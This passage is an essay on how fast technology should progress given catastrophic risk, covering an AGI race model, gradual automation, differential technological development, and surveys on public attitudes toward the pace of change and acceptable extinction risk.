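Waiting is less attractive to a developer whose rival will go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build AGI, where the winner takes almost everything and a disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose the winner gains 100, and whoever deploys first has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs each developer 1,000. If one developer deploys first, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −300. Deploying is better by 70, however bad the disaster would be, because the developer suffers from it either way. Both therefore race, although each expects the result to be terrible. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

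This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy. If the rival would also hold back, deploying is worth −230 and waiting is worth 0, so waiting is better. This result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If each developer lost 100 in a disaster instead of 1,000, deploying would be worth 40, and neither would hold back. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. He replies that they study developers who have not yet started racing, while his own model covers a race already under way. Even during a race, though, an agreement could work if each side could check that the other had stopped. Tan thinks such checks could slow the race during development but would become unreliable near the end, when one side might be tempted to break away.

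Tan proposes making developers share the prize and pay for disasters. If the winner had to give the loser half, going first would bring no advantage. Making developers pay for disasters is harder, because no court could collect damages after the worst ones. He argues that the threat of having to pay would still deter reckless deployment, but a company can't lose more than it owns.

Competition matters less when a technology's harms stay in the country that uses it. A country worried about what AI will do to its schools can wait and learn from other countries that try it. Some country has to go first, but each would prefer that another did, so Gans's argument for early use applies more to the world as a whole than to any one country.

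### Workers who need time to move

The speed of change can also cause harm. Suppose firms can replace 500,000 workers, each of whom does $40,000 of work a year for a wage of $40,000, with machines that do the same work for $30,000. Other employers can take on only 100,000 of these workers a year. If firms install all the machines at once, the average worker is unemployed for two and a half years. During that time, society spends $30,000 a year on a machine to do what the worker was already doing, for a total waste of $37.5 billion. If firms instead replace 100,000 workers a year, nobody has to wait for a new job, and society avoids the waste without losing any of the real gains. But each firm saves $10,000 a year per job by acting immediately, so it has no reason to delay.

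Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers often can't borrow against their future wages. Their incomes fall while they look for new work or retrain, so they would gladly give up some later income for more money now. Firms don't take this into account when they decide how fast to automate. Slower automation keeps wages higher in the years when these workers most need the money, but lowers output later. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government should slow automation for the sake of efficiency, even if it doesn't care about inequality.

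The best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model is a large slowdown, in which half of the eventual automation takes 47 years instead of the 20 it takes without intervention. They estimate that this raises welfare by 4%, after allowing for the output lost through delay. If this is a permanent rise in consumption, as such figures usually are, it is worth about as much as a two-year advance at 2% growth. They also find that slowing automation still brings important gains when the government already provides generous social insurance to people who lose their jobs.

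Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar conclusion about trade as well as technology. They recommend temporary taxes that spread the change over a longer period, taking into account existing income taxes and assistance programmes. They also consider that a tax protecting old jobs gives people less reason to look for new ones, which reduces the benefit of the extra time. They apply the method to import competition from China and to the automation of routine jobs.

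These slowdowns lower growth only temporarily. Once displaced workers have found other jobs or retired, and younger people have trained for different work, there is no longer a reason to hold automation back. But firms and workers who benefit from a temporary tax may campaign to keep it.

Delay can also make adjustment harder if the workforce is ageing. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older workers are more likely to give up looking for work and less likely to finish retraining. Fast automation and an older workforce together then do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In his model, faster automation is better when the displaced workers are young. This gives a country with an ageing workforce a reason not to delay automation too long, but it also makes gradual change more important once the workers are old.

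The case for slowing down is much weaker when a technology is far better than the workers it replaces. If each machine did $80,000 of work a year for $30,000, the firm would gain $50,000 and the displaced worker would lose $40,000, so society would gain $10,000 a year even while the worker remained unemployed. It would then be better to install the machines at once and compensate the workers from the gains, provided the government could collect and distribute the money.

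## One overall pace or a choice among technologies

A government that taxes automation or delays a powerful AI system changes the pace of one technology and leaves most others alone. Nobody can speed up or slow down all of progress at once. Legislatures set research budgets, donors choose projects and companies decide what to develop, and nearly all of these decisions affect some fields more than others. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that economic growth in general may do both good and harm, but that any particular policy for raising it probably has a more lopsided effect. The order in which technologies arrive may therefore matter more than the overall pace.

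### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, defining it as trying to slow the use of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He thought that a technology with large commercial potential would probably arrive whatever governments did. Imperfect rules may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on destructive self-replicating machines could be fatal. He argued that people have more influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over which comes first.

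In biology, Bostrom would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and would delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Suppose that small groups will be able to engineer a deadly virus in 15 years, that a vaccine against all such viruses will arrive in 20 years, and that the hazard in between is 0.2% a year.

| Change | Virus possible after | Vaccine arrives after | Years of exposure | Cumulative risk |
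|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 20 years | 5 | 1% |
| Everything comes one year sooner | 14 | 19 | 5 | 1% |
| All research is 5% faster | 14.3 | 19 | 4.8 | 0.95% |
| Only the vaccine comes one year sooner | 15 | 19 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Vaccine one year sooner, virus one year later | 16 | 19 | 3 | 0.6% |

Moving all technologies forward by a year starts the dangerous period sooner without shortening it. Bringing only the vaccine forward by a year removes about four times as much risk as making all research 5% faster for two decades.

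Slowing just one dangerous technology can leave people exposed to the others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that AI is probably the largest single transition risk, so delaying it by another year might make humanity safer even if other dangerous technologies went ahead. But it advises against delaying superintelligent AI for centuries while the others advance, because together they bring far more risk than waiting itself does. Slowing all of these technologies together would avoid this problem, if countries could agree to do it.

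### The argument from leverage

In the 2021 forum debate *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, argued that general economic growth is a weak way to raise or lower that risk. Only a small part of any growth goes to the most harmful activities or to preventing disasters, so people can achieve much more by working on those areas directly.

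For example, suppose the world spends $2 trillion a year on research, with 0.5% going to the most dangerous work and 0.05% to protection against it. If a donor spread $100 million evenly over all research, dangerous work would get $500,000 and protection would get $50,000. Spending on each would grow by 0.005%. If the donor spent the whole sum on protection, spending on protection would grow by 10%, or 2,000 times as much.

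This argument doesn't depend on whether faster progress makes the world safer. Shulman thought that even people who believe faster growth does more harm than good would mostly not find it important enough to oppose when they could work on more urgent dangers. He also thought that most research in energy, agriculture and medicine has little effect on existential risk, so people should judge it by its ordinary benefits.

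Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noted that the world spends about 2% of GDP on research and development, while almost nobody works on existential risk. He cited Ord's rough target of 0.1% of GDP for reducing that risk, about what people spend on ice cream, and said this would be around 1,000 times what was being spent at the time. That implies spending was about a millionth of GDP. If it grew only in line with the economy, it would rise by about $1 for every $1 million added to GDP.

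Advocates of growth can answer that research returns more than it costs, about $13 in benefits per dollar on Jones and Summers's original estimate. Even so, a dollar spent directly on protection would buy about 75,000 times as much protection as a dollar spent on research. That ratio may be too high, because Todd's figure leaves out ordinary public health and diplomacy, which also help prevent catastrophes, and because a richer society may spend a larger share of its income on safety. But even if a thousandth of any extra income went to protection, a dollar spent on it directly would buy 75 times as much.

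This advantage shrinks as spending on protection rises. If the benefit of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, reaching Ord's target would cut that benefit to a thousandth of its present level. Shulman expected efforts to raise growth to become more competitive as that happened, except in the few fields that add most to the danger. Todd also said that someone with an exceptional talent for progress work might be 10 to 100 times more effective there, which could outweigh the average difference. His best guess was that faster technological progress is good on the whole, but not the most urgent priority.

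### Christiano's case against general progress as a priority

In a 2014 essay, Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering the very long run. He starts from the ethical premise that a future person's welfare counts for nearly as much as a present person's, which means people in the far future matter more in total. He accepts that for anyone concerned only with the next 100 years, or perhaps 500, the usual argument for progress is correct and probably decisive.

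His second premise explains why technology and quality of life have risen together. Better technology improves the lives of the people who have it and helps them develop still better technology. Someone who knows this can ask how long the process will last instead of assuming the historical pattern will continue.

The third premise is that growth has physical limits. At 0.02% a year, a hundredth of the modern rate, 50 million years of growth would multiply output by a number with more than 4,000 digits, far larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Yet 50 million years is about 1% of the sun's remaining life. If humanity lasts that long, progress will have levelled off well before the end, and people will live in what Christiano calls a "saturated" world, where their quality of life will hardly depend on how early their ancestors grew rich. If the world of 1800 had jumped straight to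 the conditions of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, but everything afterwards would have happened the same way, 100 years sooner.

Progress could still have a permanent effect by helping humanity survive. Christiano's final premise is that people create almost all the dangers that could permanently change the future. Faster progress therefore hastens those dangers almost as much as it hastens the ability to cope with them. He concludes that the far future depends mainly on how fast people create problems compared with how fast they solve them, which he considers about ten times as important as the overall pace.

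One reader objected that natural disasters don't wait for technology, so humanity should be as advanced as possible when one comes. Christiano put the chance of such an event below 0.01% a year, and the reader pointed out that this could still add up to 10% over 1,000 years. But the 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues implies a much lower risk of natural extinction over that period, probably below about 1.2% judging by how long our species has survived, and below about 0.12% judging by the longer record of the human genus.

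A stronger objection is that some man-made dangers are state risks, which faster progress reduces, so pace also affects survival. This weakens Christiano's claim that the overall pace has little effect on the far future, but it doesn't show that pace matters more than the order in which technologies arrive.

Christiano called the disagreement painful because he thinks society greatly underestimates how much growth helps people alive today and their grandchildren. His argument gives people who care mostly about those generations no reason to put anything ahead of growth.

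### Wisdom before power

Tomasik extends the idea from technologies to knowledge in general. He borrows the term "differential intellectual progress", which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used to mean prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. He wants society to become wiser before it becomes more powerful, so he would prioritize social science, followed by the humanities and pure sciences. He is warier of fields with more technological uses, such as computer science.

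He says everyone agrees that a richer world will probably think more carefully about its choices. He asks whether a society that reached a given level of income slowly would be wiser than one that reached it quickly. If people in the Middle Ages had developed technology fast enough to come close to building AI, their institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubts they would have become as good as institutions shaped by centuries more experience.

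Whether faster growth is better depends on what happens to wisdom when the economy stands still. Suppose every doubling of income adds 10 points of wisdom, and every year adds 0.2 points regardless of growth. At 2% growth, income doubles in 35 years and wisdom rises by 17 points. At 2.1%, the doubling takes just over 33 years and wisdom rises by only 16.7 points. But if institutions instead lose 0.2 points of wisdom every year regardless of growth, wisdom rises by 3 points at 2% growth and 3.3 points at 2.1%, so faster growth is better.

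Tomasik suspects that slower growth is safer, but he admits there is evidence on both sides. Conditions are fairly good now and might worsen during a long wait, for example if a new cold war began. Shulman told him that rising incomes go together with stable democracy and peace. A cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up military research. So slowing growth to delay AI might bring it sooner if the slowdown made conflict more likely.

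In his Forethought essay, Ord concludes that if speeding up all kinds of progress together turned out to be harmful, advocates of progress should promote the right kinds instead, such as moral or institutional progress. He notes that they may then have to support delaying some science and economic growth, which is an uncomfortable consequence. For example, if moving all progress forward by a year is worth −1 and moving only the good kinds forward is worth +2, then moving the rest forward is worth −3, assuming the effects add up.

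### Sorting technologies in advance

A selective policy requires people to know which technologies are dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes several cases where well-informed people disagree. A missile shield might make a country more willing to strike first by reducing its fear of retaliation, even though the shield looks defensive. Nuclear weapons that can survive an attack could destroy another country, though their purpose is to deter war. Vaccines can help an attacker who protects his own side before releasing a disease.

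Bostrom's 2002 list has also become harder to defend. He wanted superintelligence developed early, partly because it could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology, and he recommended pursuing surveillance "as vigorously as possible". Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. People worried more about nanotechnology in 2002 than they do now, and Nielsen wonders how much such lists reflect the fears of their time.

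Research funders will make mistakes about which technologies have military uses, since even military censors have made them. Sandberg gives a Cold War example in *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book to help design stealth bombers.

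But funders don't have to classify every technology, since they can choose the clear cases. Sandberg thinks people can foresee danger more easily when it comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. It is clear, for example, that experiments that make a virus more contagious are risky and that a vaccine against that whole family of viruses would help. Engineers are developing encryption that quantum computers can't break, before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption. The effects of technologies with many uses, such as AI, are much harder to predict.

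How often a funder has to be right depends on how much harm its mistakes do. If a good choice lowers risk by one unit and a bad one raises it by one, being right slightly more than half the time is enough. If a bad choice raises risk by five units, the funder has to be right more than five times out of six. A funder can reasonably expect to meet that standard for face masks and disease monitoring, but probably not for brain implants, which Nielsen says some people consider obviously defensive and others obviously offensive.

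### When general progress spills over

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that governments could hold back dangerous technologies one at a time. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* recounts, he thought the sciences were so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work in the long run. Attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps five years.

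Spillovers also weaken the leverage argument. Two laboratories can't spend the same $1,000 grant, but both can benefit from a discovery that makes computers cheaper. General progress may therefore speed up dangerous research by far more than that research's small share of spending suggests. It can speed up protective research in the same way, so the balance depends on which of the two benefits more from the new tools.

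Even a temporary delay can be valuable if a defence is on its way. In the vaccine example, holding back the engineered virus for the five years that von Neumann thought possible would remove the five-year dangerous period. Nielsen likewise thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Door locks don't stop determined burglars, but most people still find them useful. He suggests that public opposition has prevented or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

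Bans have a mixed record. Sandberg finds that they work best when a technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. An international ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and most countries have supported it. American controls on exports of strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because people could easily copy the software and trade it online. A method for making viruses that fits in a computer file would probably be hard to control for the same reason.

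### Whether governments can do it well

Selective policy also gives interest groups something to lobby for. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of pressure from the dairy industry. A government with the power to hold back dangerous technologies could end up using it to protect established companies from competitors.

Many people in progress studies doubt that anyone could choose wisely which technologies to speed up or slow down. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes a common view in the movement, that nobody knows what the distant future holds or can influence it in a controlled way. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for the order of future inventions, but a weaker reason to doubt that better disease monitoring would help in a pandemic, whatever else happens. It also makes predictions about the long-term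 benefits of faster growth less reliable.

Some governments have already changed the order in which technologies mature. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink et al. (2024) cite low-emission energy as evidence that people can sometimes both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels fell by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so early support helped make later panels cheap. But people already knew that burning fossil fuels caused pollution, and engineers had working solar panels to improve. Funders who want to prepare for an unknown technology have neither a known problem to address nor a working product to improve.

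Speeding up protection also takes less agreement than stopping something dangerous, because one willing funder is enough to start a project, while a single careless laboratory can defeat a ban. Suppose 20 funders each have an independent 10% chance of supporting a useful defence. The chance that at least one does is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If 20 laboratories each have the same independent 10% chance of carrying out a dangerous experiment, the chance that at least one does is also 88%.

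This may help explain the appeal of "defensive acceleration", which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, first set out. *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes it as a version of Bostrom's idea that emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down attack. It needs less political power than Bostrom's original proposal, but it offers little help against a danger that nobody can find a defence against.

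### Decisions about the overall pace

Some policies do change the speed of many fields at once. A finance minister who raises the science budget by 1% usually can't predict what the extra researchers will discover. Immigration rules for scientists and taxes on business investment also have broad effects. The leverage argument implies that a donor should fund protection instead of general research, but it doesn't settle these decisions, because a minister has to set some budget, tax rate or visa limit anyway. For these choices, it matters whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk, and how much risk people would accept for more growth.

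Immigration may be an especially good opportunity for people who want faster progress. Tomasik thinks competition and politics already push hard for growth in most areas, so extra effort adds little. He mentions open borders as an exception, because voters may see a conflict between what helps the world economy and what helps their own country's. A campaign to let more researchers move to where they can do their best work could therefore speed up progress more than another campaign for a popular policy.

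Broad policies still favour some fields over others. If most of the new visas went to computer scientists, AI would speed up more than vaccine research. A tax credit for company research would do most for products that companies can sell and little for treaties or moral philosophy. A minister should therefore judge both the general change in pace and the effect on particular fields, and may be able to correct the effect on particular fields without giving up the general change. If governments added $20 billion to the $2 trillion research budget in the earlier example, they could reserve 1% of the increase, or $200 million, for protective work. Protective work would then grow by 20% and dangerous work by about 1%.

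## Why few people hold an explicit preference between growth and risk

A minister who sets a research budget affects both growth and danger, but hardly any minister has said how much extra growth would make up for a given increase in danger. Most voters haven't either. Many people have a view on whether life is changing too fast for them, but very few can say how much extra extinction risk they would accept for an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth.

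### What people say about the pace of change

Since the 1970s, pollsters have asked Americans how strongly they agree or disagree that "Science makes our way of life change too fast." *Science and Technology*, a review of public opinion by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, reports that 47% of adults agreed in 2022. The share was 33% in 2004, but an older NCSES table gives 53% for 1979, so the present level isn't new. The more recent figures come from the General Social Survey.

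In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline* (2023), 33% of respondents said that science was changing life too quickly, 15% said too slowly, and 51% said the pace was about right.

Europeans seem more worried. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, *European citizens’ knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology*, 63% of respondents agreed that science makes life change too fast and 17% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 43% in Denmark and the Netherlands to 90% in Greece.

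The newest American figure is much lower. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, reports in *Americans’ Evolving Views on Science* (2025) that 29% agreed in September 2025, down from 41% in 1998. The 1998 date may be wrong, because the General Social Survey codebook lists what looks like the same question, *scichng*, only for 1988. That question lets people only agree or disagree, and it describes fast change as "one trouble with science", so the fall from 47% in 2022 to 29% in 2025 could come from the wording.

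| Survey | Sample | Choices offered | Said that life changes too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 2022 | 1,235 US adults | Four levels of agreement | 47% |
| Pew Research Center, 2023 | 8,842 US adults | Too quickly, too slowly, about right | 33% |
| Eurobarometer, 2024 | 26,510 people in the EU | Levels of agreement, with a neutral answer | 63% |
| NORC, 2025 | 1,122 US adults | Probably just agree or disagree | 29% |

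None of these questions mentions growth or catastrophe. Someone might agree because social media is tiring or because a new machine threatens their job. Many of those who agree also want more science. In 2022, 88% of Americans said the federal government should support basic research, so at least 35% held both opinions (47 + 88 − 100). In Europe, 83% thought science and technology had a good influence on society overall, so at least 46% thought this and also found the changes too fast.

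No sound survey appears to have asked a representative sample how much catastrophic risk they would accept in return for a technology's benefits. Surveys about AI usually ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, but the answers don't show how much risk people would accept. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might find anything above 1% intolerable, while someone with a lower estimate might accept more. A useful survey would describe a specific benefit, offer it at several levels of risk, and check that people who accept the higher risks also accept the lower ones.

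### The few who have named a figure

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter", and some readers mistook it for his estimate of the danger from AI. His separate estimate of the chance that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction is also about 2%. He thinks the race is about as likely, or perhaps likelier, to play a central part in saving humanity.

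Aaronson's figure is the risk he would accept for a single prize, the answers. It doesn't involve growth or time, so it doesn't give the slope of an indifference curve between growth and risk. With log utility and a 2% discount rate, a 2% risk of extinction would be just worth accepting to bring progress forward by about seven years. With a relative risk aversion of 2, it would be just worth accepting for about 15 years. Aaronson doesn't say how many years of progress he would give up for the answers.

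In 2019, in a discussion of Cowen's book on growth in the online journal Cato Unbound, the economist Eli Dourado tried to get Cowen to give a figure for how cautious society should be. He imagined an action with a 50% chance of tripling the world's wealth at once and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. On average, wealth would rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Dourado expected Cowen to refuse this gamble but not every gamble like it, because a society that judged each action by its worst possible result could hardly grow at all. He asked Cowen how to choose this figure, the "coefficient of social risk aversion".

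Dourado also asked whether new facts could change that number. If the universe contains many civilizations, the loss of one may matter less, just as people accept some risk to individual lives. He cited ʻOumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that might have been artificial, as slight evidence that civilizations are common.

In his reply in Cato Unbound, Cowen refused a double-or-nothing bet at 51 to 49 but didn't name a coefficient of risk aversion. He added that his arguments apply best to futures within the range of current economic growth. His refusal shows only that the highest risk he would accept for a doubling is below 49%. Under the formulas behind Jones's limits, the highest acceptable risk for doubling everyone's income is about 9% with log utility and 3.7% with a relative risk aversion of 2. For Dourado's tripling, the limits are 14% and 5%. People with either set of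 preferences would turn down both bets, so it would take much safer bets to tell them apart.

Rob Wiblin had questioned Cowen about the same conflict on Conversations with Tyler in 2018. He asked why Cowen concentrated on making growth faster instead of making sure it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that he wants sustainable growth, which covers both, and that growth and stability go together at most margins. He said, for example, that a poor country is easier to conquer and that cleaner air makes workers healthier and more productive. Wiblin agreed that it would be very bad if America stopped growing, but he doubted that raising growth from 4% to 8% would make it more stable.

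Cowen replied that the American economy was growing by only 2.7% a year, even with a large fiscal stimulus, and didn't seem close to growing dangerously fast. That is a reason to want more growth than America had in 2018. But he didn't say what rate of growth would be dangerous, or how much danger he would accept in exchange for more growth.

Crawford's 2021 forum thread, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, contains more definite answers. Bostrom had valued a cut of one percentage point in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. Crawford asked whether a cut of 0.001 points would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. He called this a Pascal's mugging, which means giving up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormous. One participant said yes in the abstract, but thought that nobody could recognize such a small cut in practice. Somebody with a billion-dollar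 project could probably persuade this participant that the project had at least a 0.001% chance of success.

Shulman said that he wouldn't accept a delay of 10 million years for the same cut, since everyone alive today would die before the benefits came. By Bostrom's reasoning, such a delay would be worthwhile only if the future lasted about a trillion years. The delay Shulman refused was a thousand times longer than the one in the other answer, so the two participants could have the same exchange rate, anywhere between 10 million and 10 billion years of delay per percentage point of risk reduction.

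Others in the thread didn't name a rate. One said people who work on existential risk have no agreed answer. Another described a "grey area" where they didn't know how to make the trade, but thought few real decisions fell into it. Crawford wondered whether he leaned towards speed because he sympathized with the person-affecting view, and thought he might lean less that way if people were already immortal.

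Even these people, who were unusually interested in the subject, mostly gave a single figure or refused an extreme offer, and none described a whole indifference curve.

### No occasion to choose

People reveal how much they value their own safety when they choose between a safer job and a better-paid one, or between a safer car and a cheaper one. Nobody offers them a choice between 2% growth with a yearly hazard of 0.1% and 2.1% growth with a hazard of 0.11%, and a voter has almost no influence over either growth or the hazard.

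Experience wouldn't teach people much about such a choice either. If civilization didn't survive, nobody would be left to learn from it, and surviving a century would be only weak evidence that the hazard was the lower one. Civilization has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century at the lower hazard and 89.6% at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two hazards equally likely, and then saw civilization survive for 100 years, should raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 50.25%.

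People state explicit figures when they have to write a rule, as we would expect if most people lack an explicit preference because they don't have to choose. American agencies put a price on a life because they have to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. When the AI Futures Project had to describe how regulators might slow AI companies, it suggested, as an example, a ceiling on existential risk of 1% a month.

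This explains why people have no number for the tradeoff between growth and risk, but not why they would have no opinion, since people often hold strong views about things they will never decide. Nearly everyone in Pew's survey chose one of the three answers about pace.

### Uncertainty about which way speed changes risk

Someone could know how much danger they would accept for growth and still not know what pace to want, because faster progress might make civilization either safer or less safe. One participant in Crawford's thread used a simulation to show how little it might take to reverse the answer. The simulated world consists of many large projects whose quality, Q, follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A good project, with positive Q, adds Q³ to the value of the future. A bad project, with negative Q, changes it by Q⁷, which is also negative. The exponent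 is higher for bad projects because it may be easier to destroy the world than to improve it.

A project changes the value of the future by about −1.1 on average if average quality is 0.6, and by about +0.2 if it is 0.7. Nobody can measure the quality of human projects that precisely, and the powers of 3 and 7 are also made up. Two people with almost the same view of the world could therefore disagree about whether it needs more projects or fewer.

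But people can be uncertain about a policy's effect on risk and still know whether they favor it. Suppose a policy would raise annual growth from 2% to 2.1%, and would either raise or lower the yearly hazard by 0.01 percentage points. With log utility and an r of 2% (the discount rate plus the hazard rate), the extra growth would compensate for an increase in the yearly hazard of up to 0.0125 percentage points. Someone with these preferences should therefore want the policy even if it were certain to raise the hazard by 0.01 points.

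With a relative risk aversion of 2 and an r of 0.2%, the same growth makes up for only 0.00012 points. The policy is then worthwhile only if the chance that it increases the hazard is below about 50.6%. People who care a lot about the distant future would need to know the odds almost exactly, while those who care mostly about the next few decades might not need to know them at all.

This fits what several people wrote in the thread. Those who thought mainly about existential risk often couldn't tell whether faster progress was good. One of them was ambivalent on those grounds but still strongly favoured more progress, because they also took seriously other moral views that gave it great weight. Uncertainty about risk may therefore explain why many longtermists (people who care a great deal about the distant future) have no firm preference about speed. It can't explain why most of the public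 has none, unless the public cares about the distant future as much as longtermists do.

### Numbers too small to feel

An extra hazard of 0.01 percentage points a year is hard to imagine. Most people would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a suitcase, but few would ignore the 800,000 deaths a year, on average, that the same chance of death implies for 8 billion people. The benefit is just as hard to imagine. An extra tenth of a percentage point of annual growth changes almost nothing in a year, but after 500 years it makes society about 63% richer than it would otherwise have been.

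*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to interest the public in the dangers of AI, offers some evidence that warnings of extinction fail to move people. Among its 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. The paper's explanations are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and can't connect extinction with their own lives.

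The test measured which messages might lead people to act, so it doesn't show how people compare growth with danger. Respondents may also have cared less about the extinction messages because they didn't believe them. If small numbers were the main obstacle, people should be able to give an exchange rate easily when the numbers are large. Dourado's 50% chance of destruction is easy to understand, and most people would probably refuse it at once, but they would still find it hard to name the highest risk they would accept.

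Small numbers also cause trouble for people who are comfortable with arithmetic. The participant who would trade 10,000 years for a cut of 0.001 points worried that rough estimates could make almost any project look good enough. This is a reason to distrust claims about tiny changes in risk, but people can still say how much such a change would be worth if it were real.

### Refusing to trade survival at all

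Some people may have no exchange rate between growth and risk because they think nobody should put a price on humanity's survival. Psychologists call such values sacred or protected. Parents might similarly refuse to say how much money they would take for a 1% chance of losing a child, even though they accept a small risk every day by driving their children to school.

Dourado considered a rule that would put this refusal into practice. Society would reject any gamble that could destroy civilization and go by the average result in all other cases. But almost every large policy has some chance, however small, of making a catastrophe more likely, and so does doing nothing. If every option carried some risk, the rule would reject them all. If society instead always chose the policy with the least risk, it would have to give up a century of growth to avoid a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction.

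Crawford asked about this in the thread, and the people who worried most about extinction didn't defend the absolute view. One thought that most longtermists wouldn't accept unlimited sacrifices for any cut in risk, however small, though a few might. Shulman said that he wouldn't support arbitrarily large sacrifices by people now alive for tiny cuts in risk. Another participant thought an existential catastrophe was at least 1,000 times as bad as a global catastrophe that humanity was certain to recover from, which puts a very high but still limited value on preventing it.

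The refusal may be more common among the public, and it may be a refusal to answer rather than a settled belief that nothing can outweigh extinction. People have good reasons to refuse. Someone who names a figure gives others permission to impose that much risk, and usually can't control what happens next.

### Taking sides

People may also judge technology by how it reflects on the group they belong to. In the Pew survey, 43% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats (including people who lean towards each party) said that science was changing life too quickly. Americans' views also vary with how much they know about science. In 2018, 61% of people who answered few factual questions correctly agreed that science makes life change too fast, compared with 36% of those who answered many correctly, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2020).

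These gaps don't show that identity causes the answers. Republicans and Democrats may differ in age or education, and Pew found that older people and people with less education were more likely to find the pace too fast. The parties also differ little on whether America should lead the world in science, which 51% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats consider very important.

Aaronson is unusually frank about how his history affects his view of AI. He says he has spent his life opposing people who fear and hold back anyone cleverer than themselves, from school bullies to totalitarian governments. Fearing an AI because it is intelligent feels to him like joining the bullies. He calls this an emotional answer to an emotional question. He also has an explicit figure for acceptable risk, so attachment to one side doesn't prevent someone from setting one.

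Group loyalty usually gives people more opinions, including firm ones about subjects they have hardly considered. But it may keep them from thinking about how much progress they would trade for how much safety, because someone who supports either one as a cause doesn't need to say. One participant in Crawford's thread said that some of the disagreement between the two movements might be only messaging, with both sides about equally keen on each particular technology, but guessed that more of it came from real differences over how much promise and danger those technologies bring. Even so, Crawford said he was close to agreeing with every point when another participant listed what people worried about existential risk tend to believe, including that it's fine to improve crop yields and that the answer to AI risk is to build safe AI.

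### Answers made up on the spot

Perhaps most people have no opinion about the pace of progress until somebody asks, and then make one up from whatever comes to mind. If so, the form of the question would strongly affect the answer, as it may have in surveys. When pollsters asked Americans whether they agreed or disagreed that science made life change too fast, 47% agreed. When Pew offered "about right" as an answer a year later, half of respondents chose it and only a third said the pace was too fast.

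The European results suggest the same thing. The share who agreed that life was changing too fast rose by 6 percentage points between 2021 and 2024. The largest rises in the EU were in Ireland (27 points), Estonia (21) and Belgium (21). In all three countries, Eurobarometer had switched completely from online interviews in 2021, which the pandemic had made necessary, to face-to-face interviews in 2024. It is hard to believe that the Irish became almost twice as worried in three years. People may answer differently when they face an interviewer, or the online surveys may have reached different people.

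But the answers aren't random. In the American series, agreement stayed between 36% and 41% from 1992 to 2001 and has stayed between 47% and 52% since 2014. The answers also vary with age and education in ways that make sense. Older people, for example, have more habits to change. People seem to have a real but vague feeling about how quickly their own lives are changing. They would have to make up the rest during the interview, including how much extinction risk they would accept for growth.

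This explanation and the lack of any occasion to choose support each other, because people rarely work out a preference they will never use. Together they seem to explain most of the public's lack of an explicit preference. Uncertainty about risk matters more for the few people who have studied the subject.

If people do construct their answers, researchers would need to be unusually careful when surveying them about acceptable risk. Someone who first hears about a 10% risk might settle on 3%, and someone who first hears about a 0.01% risk might settle on 0.1%. Researchers could start different respondents at different numbers and see how much their answers differed. If they differed a lot, the average would mostly reflect how the researchers had asked the question.

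### The reversal test

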